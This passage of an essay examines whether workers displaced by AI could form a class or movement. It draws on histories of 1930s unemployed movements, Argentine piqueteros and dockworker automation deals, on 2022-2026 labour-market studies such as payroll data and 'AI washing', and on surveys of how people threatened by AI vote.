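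The researchers called the most common attitude "resignation", meaning that a family kept the house in order and looked after its children but had no plans or hopes. Marienthal is often described as worse than this, partly because Lazarsfeld's first report put 39% of the population in the "broken" group, who had given up altogether. According to the book, such figures came from the hundred neediest families in the village, which included every broken one, so the true share was about 7%. Among those hundred families, monthly income per adult was 34 schillings for the "unbroken", 30 for the resigned and 23 for the broken. Lazarsfeld expected more families to collapse as their relief ran down. The link between income and attitude may not be purely causal, but it suggests that a decent income helps people stay active.

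Marienthal was also unusual because everyone was out of work. There was nobody to fight, since workmen were already knocking down the mill and relief rates were set elsewhere. Lazarsfeld wanted further studies of towns where the unemployed lived alongside people with jobs. Jahoda went back in 1933 and concluded that only giving people work would cure the resignation. In other countries, organisers had already found that some of the unemployed would act while still out of work.

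### Britain: marches and tribunals

British unemployment passed a million in January 1921 and stayed above that level almost continuously until 1940. Hayburn, in *The National Unemployed Workers' Movement, 1921-36*, traces the main organisation of the unemployed, the NUWM, to engineers who had been shop stewards (workplace union representatives) during the First World War. Employers used the slump of 1920–21 to get rid of militants, which put many experienced organisers out of work at once. More than fifty delegates founded the movement in April 1921. Many of its leaders were Communists, including its national organiser, Wal Hannington.

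Membership rose from 20,000 in mid-1931 to 37,000 at the end of the year, during protests against the new Means Test, which reduced a claimant's benefit if others in the household had an income. That was only one or two in every hundred unemployed people, and Hayburn thinks membership probably never passed 100,000. Members paid a penny a week. The national office never took in more than £1,500 in a year, and it nearly went bankrupt in 1935.

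The movement is best known for six hunger marches to London between 1922 and 1936, each with about a thousand marchers. Hayburn thinks its branches did its most important work. Almost every branch had members who learned the insurance rules and argued claimants' cases before tribunals, and many claimants got their benefit restored or increased. Branch officers were too busy with individual cases to follow headquarters' instructions to build mass councils or spread Communist doctrine, and mostly ignored them.

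The biggest victory came early in 1935, when new national scales cut many people's payments. Enormous crowds protested, above all in South Wales, where employed miners and chapel congregations marched with the unemployed, and the government suspended the cuts within weeks. The NUWM was only one of the organisers, and the protesters who had jobs probably made a big difference.

The Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) refused to deal with the NUWM because they considered it a Communist front. The TUC's general secretary once told it that he could no longer answer its letters. Hayburn thinks this was unfair to the members, few of whom ever joined the Communist Party. The TUC's own associations for the unemployed had about 50,000 members in 1934. Charities attracted more people than either, with more than 150,000 in centres where the unemployed could do work such as repairing shoes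 and furniture. The NUWM suspended its activities when war broke out in 1939, as rearmament was bringing jobs back, and it formally dissolved in 1946.

### The United States: crowds in the relief office

American Communists began organising Unemployed Councils in 1929. The party claimed that 1.25 million people joined its demonstrations on 6 March 1930. The councils then turned to neighbourhood work. Crowds carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. If a charity or city office refused someone relief, a crowd went there and stayed until the staff paid or the police arrived.

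These tactics often worked. In August 1931 police killed three people at an eviction protest in Chicago, and the mayor responded by halting evictions. When the city halved relief in 1932, some 25,000 people marched through the centre and the authorities found the money to restore it. Observers at five New York relief offices counted 196 demands by unemployed groups over thirty days in the mid-1930s, of which officials granted 107.

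Roy Rosenzweig (1976), in *Organizing the Unemployed*, estimates that there were perhaps 100,000 active members in 1933, less than 1% of the 15 million people out of work. Membership turned over constantly, and the most capable members tended to find jobs first, so the councils kept losing their leaders. A movement of people displaced by AI would have the same trouble, unless its leaders could not find new jobs.

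In 1935 the Socialist groups and others formed a national body, the Workers' Alliance of America, and the Communist councils joined it the next year. By the end of 1936 the Alliance claimed 600,000 members in 43 states. It lobbied Congress, campaigned for New Deal candidates and represented workers on the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the federal job programme. Its first big relief bill failed by an overwhelming margin. Attendance at its conventions fell from 900 delegates in 1936 to 500 in 1938. Its chairman left in 1940 to work for the WPA, and the Alliance dissolved in 1941.

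### Did organisation kill the movement?

In *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter of *Poor People's Movements* (1977), the sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the controversial argument that the unemployed won relief by causing trouble and lost it when they turned to building an organisation.

Their argument starts with relief offices, where officials gave out money at their own discretion, so a crowd that would not leave could make it easier to pay than to refuse. Relief spending by states, cities and charities rose from $71 million in 1929 to $317 million in 1932, which helped push many cities towards bankruptcy. Mayors and bankers then lobbied for federal relief. The federal government provided it after the 1932 election, and by the winter of 1934 about 20 million people were receiving relief.

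The new money came with rules for delegations. New York officials would see only three to five delegates, at most once a fortnight, and would grant no relief while a delegation was in the building, which removed the main reason for joining one. Leaders mostly accepted the rules, and some took jobs in the relief administration. Protest declined, and in 1935 the federal government began to replace direct relief with WPA jobs, which at their peak reached only about one unemployed person in four. Piven and Cloward concluded that the Alliance "did not win as much as it could, while it could".

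The first half of the argument is well supported, since officials repeatedly gave in on the spot to people who had no labour to withhold. But the unemployed could vote, and in some big industrial cities they were a majority of voters, so officials may have given in partly because they feared losing the next election. The second half is weaker. Piven and Cloward themselves report that by 1935 business was improving, city finances had recovered and the WPA had hired many of the ablest activists, so relief might have shrunk whatever the leaders did. The contrast between disruption and organisation is also less clear than it seems, because Rosenzweig finds that the councils attracted members mostly by taking up individual grievances, which requires somebody to be there every week.

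Richards (2002), in *Mobilizing the powerless*, compared the British and American movements and concluded that Piven and Cloward had exaggerated how far organisation tames the poor. He found that outside organisers, such as the Communist parties, were critical in building both movements. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine *Dissent*, argues that disruption can provoke a backlash. The American strike wave of 1946–47 led Congress to pass the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions.

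Scholars also disagree about how much depended on sympathetic politicians. *Lower Class Insurgency and the Political Process* (1992), a study of American newspaper reports from 1890 to 1940, identifies a change in the political environment as key to the protests. Richards doubts that this explains such protests in general, because the unemployed also organised in 1930s Britain, where the political climate was much more hostile. A friendly government may affect what protesters get more than whether they protest.

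Even if Piven and Cloward are right, the tactic would be hard to copy. It needed an office where a clerk could decide to pay, and a crowd that lived within walking distance. Many benefit systems now take claims online and apply fixed rules, so a crowd would have no clerk to pressure.

### Argentina's piqueteros

Unemployed Argentines, who had no workplaces to strike in, disrupted other people's work by blocking roads. The government privatised the state oil company, YPF, in the early 1990s, and the company cut most of its workforce, which devastated towns that depended on it. In June 1996 people in two of those towns, Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, blocked the roads for about a week until the provincial governor came to negotiate. Protesters in other provinces copied them and became known as *piqueteros*, or picketers.

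The movement grew with the economic crisis. By one widely used count, there were 140 roadblocks in 1997 and more than 2,300 in 2002, when over a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. The largest federations had tens of thousands of members. They demanded places on government work programmes, and the government often let them distribute some of those places. This gave them the selective incentive that Olson thought the unemployed lacked, and they used the places to run soup kitchens, workshops and building projects. By 2003 a new programme was paying 150 pesos a month to around two million people who had lost their livelihoods. The crisis was so severe that the government would probably have had to act anyway, but years of roadblocks had already made relief for the unemployed a national issue.

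In June 2002 police killed two young protesters near Buenos Aires, and the outrage led President Duhalde to bring forward the presidential election. From 2003 the economy recovered, and President Kirchner gave some protest leaders government posts while others stayed in opposition. Successor groups went on blocking roads and organising informal workers. Javier Milei's government, which took office in December 2023, threatened to withdraw benefits from people who blocked roads. Movements that depend on distributing state money are vulnerable to such threats, much as Huberman and Sweezy feared that people on a basic income would be.

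### The West Coast bargain of 1960

The dockworkers of the American West Coast were in a much stronger position. Most cargo still moved by hand in the 1950s, and their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had won rules that set the size of work gangs, limited the weight of each load and sometimes made dockers handle the same cargo twice. Employers wanted to drop the rules and bring in machinery. The union's president, Harry Bridges, concluded that the union could delay the machines but not stop them, and its members should sell the rules while they were still worth something.

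In October 1960 the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers could drop most of the restrictions and introduce new equipment, as long as the work did not become unsafe or too onerous. In return they paid $29 million into a fund over about five and a half years. They also promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of mechanisation, and guaranteed them a minimum weekly income if their hours fell as a result. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension. He could also retire earlier.

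The agreement left out much of the workforce. The "B men", who ranked below the fully registered "A men", got the work the A men didn't take and had no vote in the union. The guarantee covered neither them nor casual workers. In 1963 the union and the employers jointly removed more than eighty B men in San Francisco from the register, and the lawsuit that followed lasted well over a decade. The agreement also did nothing for people who might have become dockers later, a group comparable to those who could miss out on a first job because of AI.

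Trade grew so fast in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, that the income guarantee was hardly needed. Employers saved far more than they had paid, and some members thought Bridges had settled for too little. A second agreement in 1966 raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee. In 1971 the dockers struck for more than four months, partly over who would pack and unpack containers. The 1960 agreement had given them a share of the gains from one round of machinery, but they had to fight over the next. In 2008 the union agreed to let employers automate whole terminals, and some in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since done so.

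### The East Coast, 2024–25

Dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association. Since the 1960s it has collected a royalty on containers to compensate its members for lost work. When its contract expired on 1 October 2024, about 45,000 of its members struck from Maine to Texas, in their first coastwide strike since 1977. They demanded higher pay and a ban on automation.

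The strike lasted three days. Employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and union members went back to work while the two sides negotiated over machines. President Biden had refused to use the Taft-Hartley Act to stop the strike, and in December President-elect Trump publicly took the union's side on automation. The parties reached a deal in January 2025, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it in February. The contract runs until September 2030.

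The agreement keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can bring in semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that do part of a lift by themselves, if they also add union jobs. This gives the union a real but partial say over the technology for six years. Truck drivers and warehouse workers, who also depend on the ports, have no part in the agreement.

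The dockers had what Wright called structural power. A closed port stops goods worth far more than the wages of the people who unload them, and importers cannot easily send everything elsewhere. The dockers were also unusually lucky politically, because their strike began five weeks before an election in which two parties were competing for union voters. Few office workers whose jobs are exposed to AI could do comparable damage with a three-day strike.

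### Relief or a say over machines

The movements of the unemployed won money and protection, such as benefit restored after a tribunal, an eviction stopped, a cut reversed or a place on a work programme. The dockers also won money, and on the East Coast they won limits on what employers could install. None of the three movements of the unemployed changed how any employer used a machine, and they rarely tried to. The Socialist-led federation of American unemployed leagues asked in 1932 for a shorter working day, which would have affected employers everywhere, but from day to day the groups dealt with relief officials. Their failure to influence technology is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that displaced workers cannot do so, because people who knew that a particular machine had replaced them might have made different demands.

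The best candidate for such a movement is the Swing riots of 1830, when farm labourers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines that had taken away their main winter work. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé nevertheless concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale, and that the rioters had been more successful than the Luddites. But these labourers had advantages that someone whose work has gone to a model in a distant data centre lacks. They had lost a season's work but kept their place in the village, they lived beside the machines, they could set fire to a farmer's hayricks at night, and the farmer needed them again at harvest.

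In a few cases, the unemployed also strengthened people who still had jobs. In 1934 thousands of unemployed people supported strikers at the Auto-Lite car-parts factory in Toledo, Ohio, and on the Milwaukee streetcars, and Piven and Cloward credit them with finally breaking the employers' resistance. A militant Teamsters local in Minneapolis took unemployed workers in as members. This was close to the co-operation between employed and unemployed that Marx had hoped for, and people who might have broken strikes supported them instead. Katz, in *The Chicago Unemployed Movement's Protests for Food and Housing*, adds that the movement trained activists who led unions later in the decade. But most unions dropped members who lost their jobs and could no longer pay dues, and the CIO refused when the organised unemployed asked to affiliate.

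## Labour-market data: whether people displaced by AI share a position

In Marienthal everyone knew who had lost their work and why, because one mill had closed. People who lose work to AI are spread across thousands of employers, and official statistics do not record why they lost it. Economists therefore look for AI's effect indirectly. They check whether, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do has diverged from employment in occupations whose tasks it can't.

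### What payroll records show

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2026 update of their study from a year earlier. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, and compares the groups within each age band.

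Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and only slightly less, about 4%, in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. In the same exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

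The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, and it is not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before, and their departure rate fell at least as much as it did in other occupations. Some of the people who were not hired presumably found other work, since employment of 22- to 25-year-olds as a whole fell by only 2%, although employment grew in every older age group.

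Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group. There was no such pattern in the second, where employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. A 24-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation can therefore be equally exposed to AI but have opposite job prospects.

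### What else could explain the gap

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and could have affected the same jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, though their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that make goods. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, which had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Lambert and Schindler found that it explains much of the pattern in data from online professional profiles.

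Allowing for education shrinks the gap most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only occupations with similar shares of graduates, it halved to about 9 points and was barely statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

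Exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before 2022, as Morgan Frank and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 came after November 2022. The decline continued long after interest rates had stopped rising, which is the best reason to suspect something more lasting than the business cycle.

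ADP's clients may not be typical either. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the equivalent gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. The divergence is therefore probably real for young people seeking office jobs in business, but the 19% should not be applied to the whole economy or attributed entirely to AI.

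### Studies that find little or no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workers whose employers had different policies on chatbots. According to a literature review, *AI and jobs* (2025), they found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out effects larger than about 1%. Workers reported saving only about 3% of their time. Young Danes' employment has since declined in exposed jobs too, but Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that the decline is no larger in workplaces that encourage AI use, which weakens the case that AI caused it. They also report that similar declines followed the American recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

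American payrolls in industries more exposed to AI had also not fallen relative to those in other industries by early 2026, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). The paper notes that this would be expected if AI had no effect, or if its effect were still spreading and had reached only new entrants.

Meng and Chen ask how much job loss is consistent with the null results. Employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saved roughly 0.36 hours for every hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, each percentage point of working time done with AI would reduce employment by about 0.36%. Meng and Chen re-estimated a well-known null result and found that the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.39%, so the study cannot rule out even this worst case. The calculation assumes that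 AI use rises in proportion to measured exposure, which they cannot confirm. The worst case would be a fall of only about 2% in total employment, which noisy surveys could miss even though it would affect more than three million Americans.

Official figures for late 2026 show no sign of mass displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put October unemployment at 4.1% overall and 2.6% for graduates aged 25 and over. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year. In November the economy lost 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the job losses to interest rates and inflation.

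The headline unemployment rate would miss many displaced workers. The Bureau counts anyone who did any paid work in the survey week as employed, including a freelancer who has lost nine commissions out of ten and a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but delivers parcels. It lists people who have never worked separately, and 778,000 of them were looking for a job in October, about 11% of the unemployed. The survey doesn't show how many of them would have had a first job without AI.

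### How layoffs come to be blamed on AI

The most quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tracks American employers' announcements of job cuts and the reasons they give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers had attributed 142,393 cuts to AI by the end of November 2026, compared with 54,694 a year earlier. AI accounted for 21% of all announced cuts. But Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total at 692,510, which is 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. If AI were simply adding to the usual layoffs, one would expect the total to rise.

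These are plans, and some stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The plans also cover a small part of the labour market, since American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month.

Blaming layoffs on AI rather than falling sales makes a company look modern to investors instead of badly run. This is commonly called "AI washing". Rumage (2026), in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*, reports experts' view that most companies lacked systems able to replace the people they dismissed. AI models have improved since that article appeared in March 2026, so the claim may already be less true. In October, however, Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, still said that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse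 (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

Employers have the opposite incentive on government forms, because admitting that a machine replaced people could bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of large layoffs to tick a box if technology or automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and according to the National Law Review none of them ticked it. The truth is probably somewhere between that figure and the announcements, but neither source is enough to establish where.

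California has gone further with a law, signed in September, that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation has caused a mass layoff, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) by the employment law firm Littler. This could help workers organise, because everyone dismissed would receive the same written explanation, but the employer still decides what the cause was.

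Layoff counts also miss people who were not hired. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, AI has so far reduced work mainly by reducing hiring, which no company announces. So the statistical evidence is strongest for people whose loss is less visible than a layoff. Graduates in jobs exposed to AI may be an exception, since researchers in California have found suggestive evidence that their layoff rates are higher.

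### Who is exposed depends on the measure

There are many measures of exposure to AI, and they disagree. This makes it hard to define the group as everyone in an exposed occupation, including those who have not lost anything yet, and to say that they share a position.

The measure of AI exposure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Tasks that a model can speed up directly count in full, and tasks that also need extra software count half. Other measures are based on what people actually use AI for. In one of them, tasks that users hand over to Claude count in full and tasks they do with it count half.

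In an imaginary job with ten tasks of equal length, a model can speed up three tasks directly and four more with extra software, but it cannot help with the other three. In practice, workers hand one task over to the model and do another with it.

| Way of measuring | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 tasks | 15% |
| Direct speed-up only | 3 tasks | 30% |
| Extra software counts half | 3 + ½ × 4 = 5 tasks | 50% |
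| Extra software counts in full | 3 + 4 = 7 tasks | 70% |

Measures of exposure to AI can differ in how they rank occupations as well as in the scores they give. In the Stanford data, lawyers are among the office workers with relatively low exposure. But in 2023 Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans matched the abilities of AI to the human abilities each job requires, and ranked legal services as the industry most exposed to language models. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) concludes that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable.

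The finding about young workers depends less on how exposure is measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other measures, and in each the most exposed fifth of occupations lost between 10% and 13% of its young workers, even though some occupations rank differently from one measure to another.

The choice of index matters a good deal for a claim about class, because it would determine whether a lawyer, for example, belongs to the group. The lawyer would probably not have heard of any of the indices. Andrew's objection to intellectuals who decide what a class wants applies here too, since an index would let them decide who is in it. A high score also groups people who gain from AI with people who lose by it. A senior developer whose output has doubled has the same score as the graduate whom the firm therefore did not hire.

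### Four situations

Grouping people by what they have lost is more useful and gives four main situations. Employees in the last one count as displaced workers only if their pay or hours have fallen, but they are the most likely allies of the rest.

| Situation | Best evidence of loss | Most immediate interest | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed staff | Employers' announcements | Severance, a new job at similar pay | The former employer |
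| Young people never hired | Payroll records | Entry-level jobs, support without a work record | Nobody in particular |
| Freelancers paid less | Studies of online platforms | Minimum rates, payment for training data | Clients, platforms, AI developers |
| Employees whose work is degraded | Little so far in pay data | Control over tasks and pace | Their manager |

Experience seems to protect freelancers much less than it protects people already on a payroll, though the evidence on freelancers is older. Hui and colleagues found that in the months after ChatGPT appeared, writers on a large online platform got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less. Freelancers with the best records did no better than the others, and possibly did worse. Among employees who stayed at the same firm, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. They could not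 see bonuses or tell from payroll records whether a job had become duller or more closely supervised.

These groups have conflicting interests, and the sharpest conflict is probably between people who have jobs and people who have never had one. A union that wins a promise of no layoffs protects its members but gives the firm a reason to save money by not hiring. The Pacific dockers' agreement of 1960 similarly favoured registered men. Rehiring rights for dismissed staff would also put them ahead of new graduates for jobs.

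Displaced workers would also benefit from different measures. American unemployment insurance normally requires a record of recent employment, so longer payments would help a dismissed copywriter but do nothing for a new graduate and little for a freelancer. Payments from AI developers for training data would help illustrators and writers but might not reach call-centre workers. When dismissed staff turn to freelance work, as many do, they compete with freelancers whose rates have already fallen.

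The four groups share an interest in policies that do not depend on how a person lost out. An income financed by a tax on AI companies would help all of them if it required no work record. Shorter working hours would also help if employers had to hire more people to make up the difference, though they might use AI instead. All four groups might also want a say over how fast companies deploy AI, but some of the employees would hesitate because the same tools make them more productive and harder to replace.

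People also move between the four groups. Someone who fails to find a first job may freelance for a year, then take a post checking an AI model's output, and lose it when the next model needs less checking. If such careers become common, the groups will increasingly contain the same people at different times, and their shared position will be stronger than a single month's data can show.

The losses also affect both sexes, and workers with and without degrees. In occupations that employ few graduates, such as many clerical jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap between exposed and unexposed work extends up to about age 30, so experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. Women do more exposed work than men at every age, and young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's. A movement that assumed most displaced workers were male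 programmers would misjudge who might join it.

### The precariat as a precedent

A similar argument predates generative AI. In *The Precariat* (2011), the British economist Guy Standing argued that insecure work was producing a new class. Its members have unstable jobs and no secure occupational identity. They depend on money wages, without the pensions, paid leave and sick pay that other employees get, and they have fewer effective rights as citizens. Standing called the precariat "a class-in-the-making, if not yet a class-for-itself". The book's subtitle, *The New Dangerous Class*, recalls Marx and Engels's phrase for the lumpenproletariat.

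Standing divided the precariat into people who had fallen out of old working-class communities, migrants and minorities, and educated young people who could not find the careers they had expected. He thought these groups were in conflict, because each could blame another for its insecurity. The graduates whom firms no longer hire would fit his third group well. A dismissed programmer is falling into the precariat from what Standing called the salariat, people with secure salaried jobs.

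Wright replied in *Is the Precariat a Class?* (2016). He compared economic life to a game in which people can disagree over which game to play, its rules, or moves within those rules. The choice between capitalism and socialism is about which game to play, while labour law and the welfare state are about the rules. In his view, two groups belong to different classes if their material interests differ over the game or its rules. He argued that workers in stable jobs would also benefit from most of the demands in Standing's follow-up, *A Precariat Charter* (2014), which include a basic income, although they might give them a lower priority. He also argued that the groups inside the precariat differed from one another about as much as they differed from other workers. Wright concluded that the precariat is part of the working class, perhaps the part with the strongest grievances, but not a class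 of its own.

The same test gives the same result for people displaced by AI. Rules that would help all four groups, such as an unconditional income or shorter hours, would also help most employees who have lost nothing. Demands that would help only one group, such as rehiring rights, set displaced people against each other more than against other workers. A coalition could therefore recruit from far more people than those who can prove they lost a job to AI, but displacement by itself may not give people a common identity.

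One advantage of Standing's view is that it makes people's relationship to the state part of what defines a class. With unemployment at 4%, most people who lose work to AI can expect to live on wages again, so they share the interests of other wage earners. If AI left many people permanently without work, they would depend on whatever the government chose to pay them, funded partly by taxes on those still earning. The two groups could then disagree about the rules themselves, and on Wright's own test they would begin to look like different classes.

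## Surveys and experiments: how people threatened by AI respond politically

If displacement alone does not give people a common identity, they would have to build one by noticing that others are in the same position and acting with them. The second test is whether this is happening. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and from survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen respondents different information and compare their answers. These surveys did not specifically sample people displaced by AI, so they are better evidence about people who expect to lose work to AI than about those who already have.

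### Who feels threatened

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Jacobs is affiliated with Oxford University and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. The mix of countries may slightly exaggerate the gap, because Indian respondents worried more about automation and were far more likely to be white-collar workers (84%) than respondents in the other three countries.

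In 2022 the least educated workers were the most afraid of losing work to automation. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) reports a survey of 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work in March and April of that year, before ChatGPT was released. On average they saw about a 35% chance that automation, robots or AI would take their job, or stop them finding one, within ten years. People who had not finished high school put the chance at 56%, and college graduates put it at 32%. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the percentages are not comparable, but the order of the education groups has reversed, as one would expect once AI began to write text and code. Among the best-paid tenth of workers in 2022, those under 40 already put their risk at nearly 50%.

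The danger also seems closer to workers than it did. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. That is roughly the chance of losing a job for any reason over two years, so workers were probably overestimating the risk from AI.

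Many people worry more about other workers than about themselves. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. When the economist Ladreit showed people a message about automation, they became more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own occupations. Both studies began before generative AI spread, but in 2026 Jacobs found that workers in Britain and the United States also thought AI would do more harm to society than to themselves. Workers in Denmark and India thought it would do more harm to themselves.

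This kind of worry could win votes for displaced workers. But it is not class consciousness in Thompson's sense, because people who feel sorry for those workers but do not expect to be displaced themselves are not expressing a shared interest.

### Exposed workers who expect to gain

Office workers may feel the most threatened by AI, but in Western Europe they do not seem to have moved left or asked for more redistribution. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and so improve their pay and prospects. If they expect to earn more without a much greater risk of unemployment, they have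 little to gain from higher taxes and benefits.

Many such workers have been right so far, at least in the United States, where mainly young people have lost ground in exposed occupations. To call the older workers' view false consciousness, one would have to show that they will lose ground too. That may well happen, but a 45-year-old manager who votes on the evidence of the past four years is not being foolish. The older workers' view is still a problem for displaced workers, who would need these colleagues most as allies.

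Jacobs's survey helps to explain how people can feel threatened and hopeful at once. Jacobs sorted workers by what they value most in a job. About a third chose its purpose, a quarter its pay and benefits, slightly fewer the company of other people, and the rest its status. Among workers who expected AI to replace their own job, roughly half of those who worked mainly for purpose, company or status still expected AI to be good for the number of jobs in their industry. Only 23% of those who worked mainly for pay and benefits did, and 55% expected harm.

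People who thought their own job was more at risk were also slightly more optimistic about what AI would do to their country's politics. People who expected AI to damage jobs across their whole industry were much more pessimistic, and in Britain they were more likely to say that the political and economic system was rigged. Jacobs warns that the survey cannot show which belief came first, and some respondents may give gloomy answers to every question. Still, the difference makes sense, because losing your own job can look like bad luck, or even an opportunity, whereas the decline of a whole trade happens to a group. This is another reason to think that displaced workers would find it easiest to organise by occupation.

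*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports that exposure to AI went with more support for the radical right across 26 European countries, whereas Lall found less support for the populist right. Its data come from rounds of the European Social Survey between 2016 and 2022, when few workers can have had generative AI in mind, and it measures exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with what AI patents describe. Exposure indices often identify different workers as exposed, so the two studies may cover partly different groups. I would not base a theory of how exposed workers vote on either study alone.

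### The same belief, different parties

People can also agree about what AI does and draw opposite political conclusions. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and then said what they thought would happen if a company adopted generative AI. The questions covered the company's profits, the demand for its products and their quality and price, as well as its workers' skills, wages and jobs and the inequality among them. The researchers used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four types:

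- The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills, reduce wages and hiring, make products worse and raise prices. Only the company would gain.
- Another 33.5% expected AI to make workers better at their jobs and to improve products, although they tended to expect less hiring too.
- 17% said they did not know.
- 12% expected AI to make little difference to anything.

The largest group came closer to a class analysis than any other respondents in these surveys, because they set the company's interests against those of its workers and customers. They were more likely than the second group to want governments to tax and regulate AI, but also more likely to want less immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, and less likely to choose education and retraining.

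Compared with the second group, Americans who held this view were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and Canadians who held it were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with union roots. So the belief that companies gain from AI while workers lose does not by itself lead people to the left or the right. This is much what Przeworski would have predicted, because he thought parties help decide which groups people see themselves as belonging to. These voting patterns could also change. Borwein and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has since allied itself with the big AI companies, while many of its voters still see AI as a threat to workers.

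In the United States, the people most exposed to AI may not be the most pessimistic about it. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, which it attributes to where different occupations are concentrated. In Borwein and colleagues' survey, pessimists were more likely to live in rural areas and optimists to be urban graduates. A county's vote is weak evidence about any individual in it, but a movement that recruited from exposed occupations would probably start in different places from one that recruited people angry about AI.

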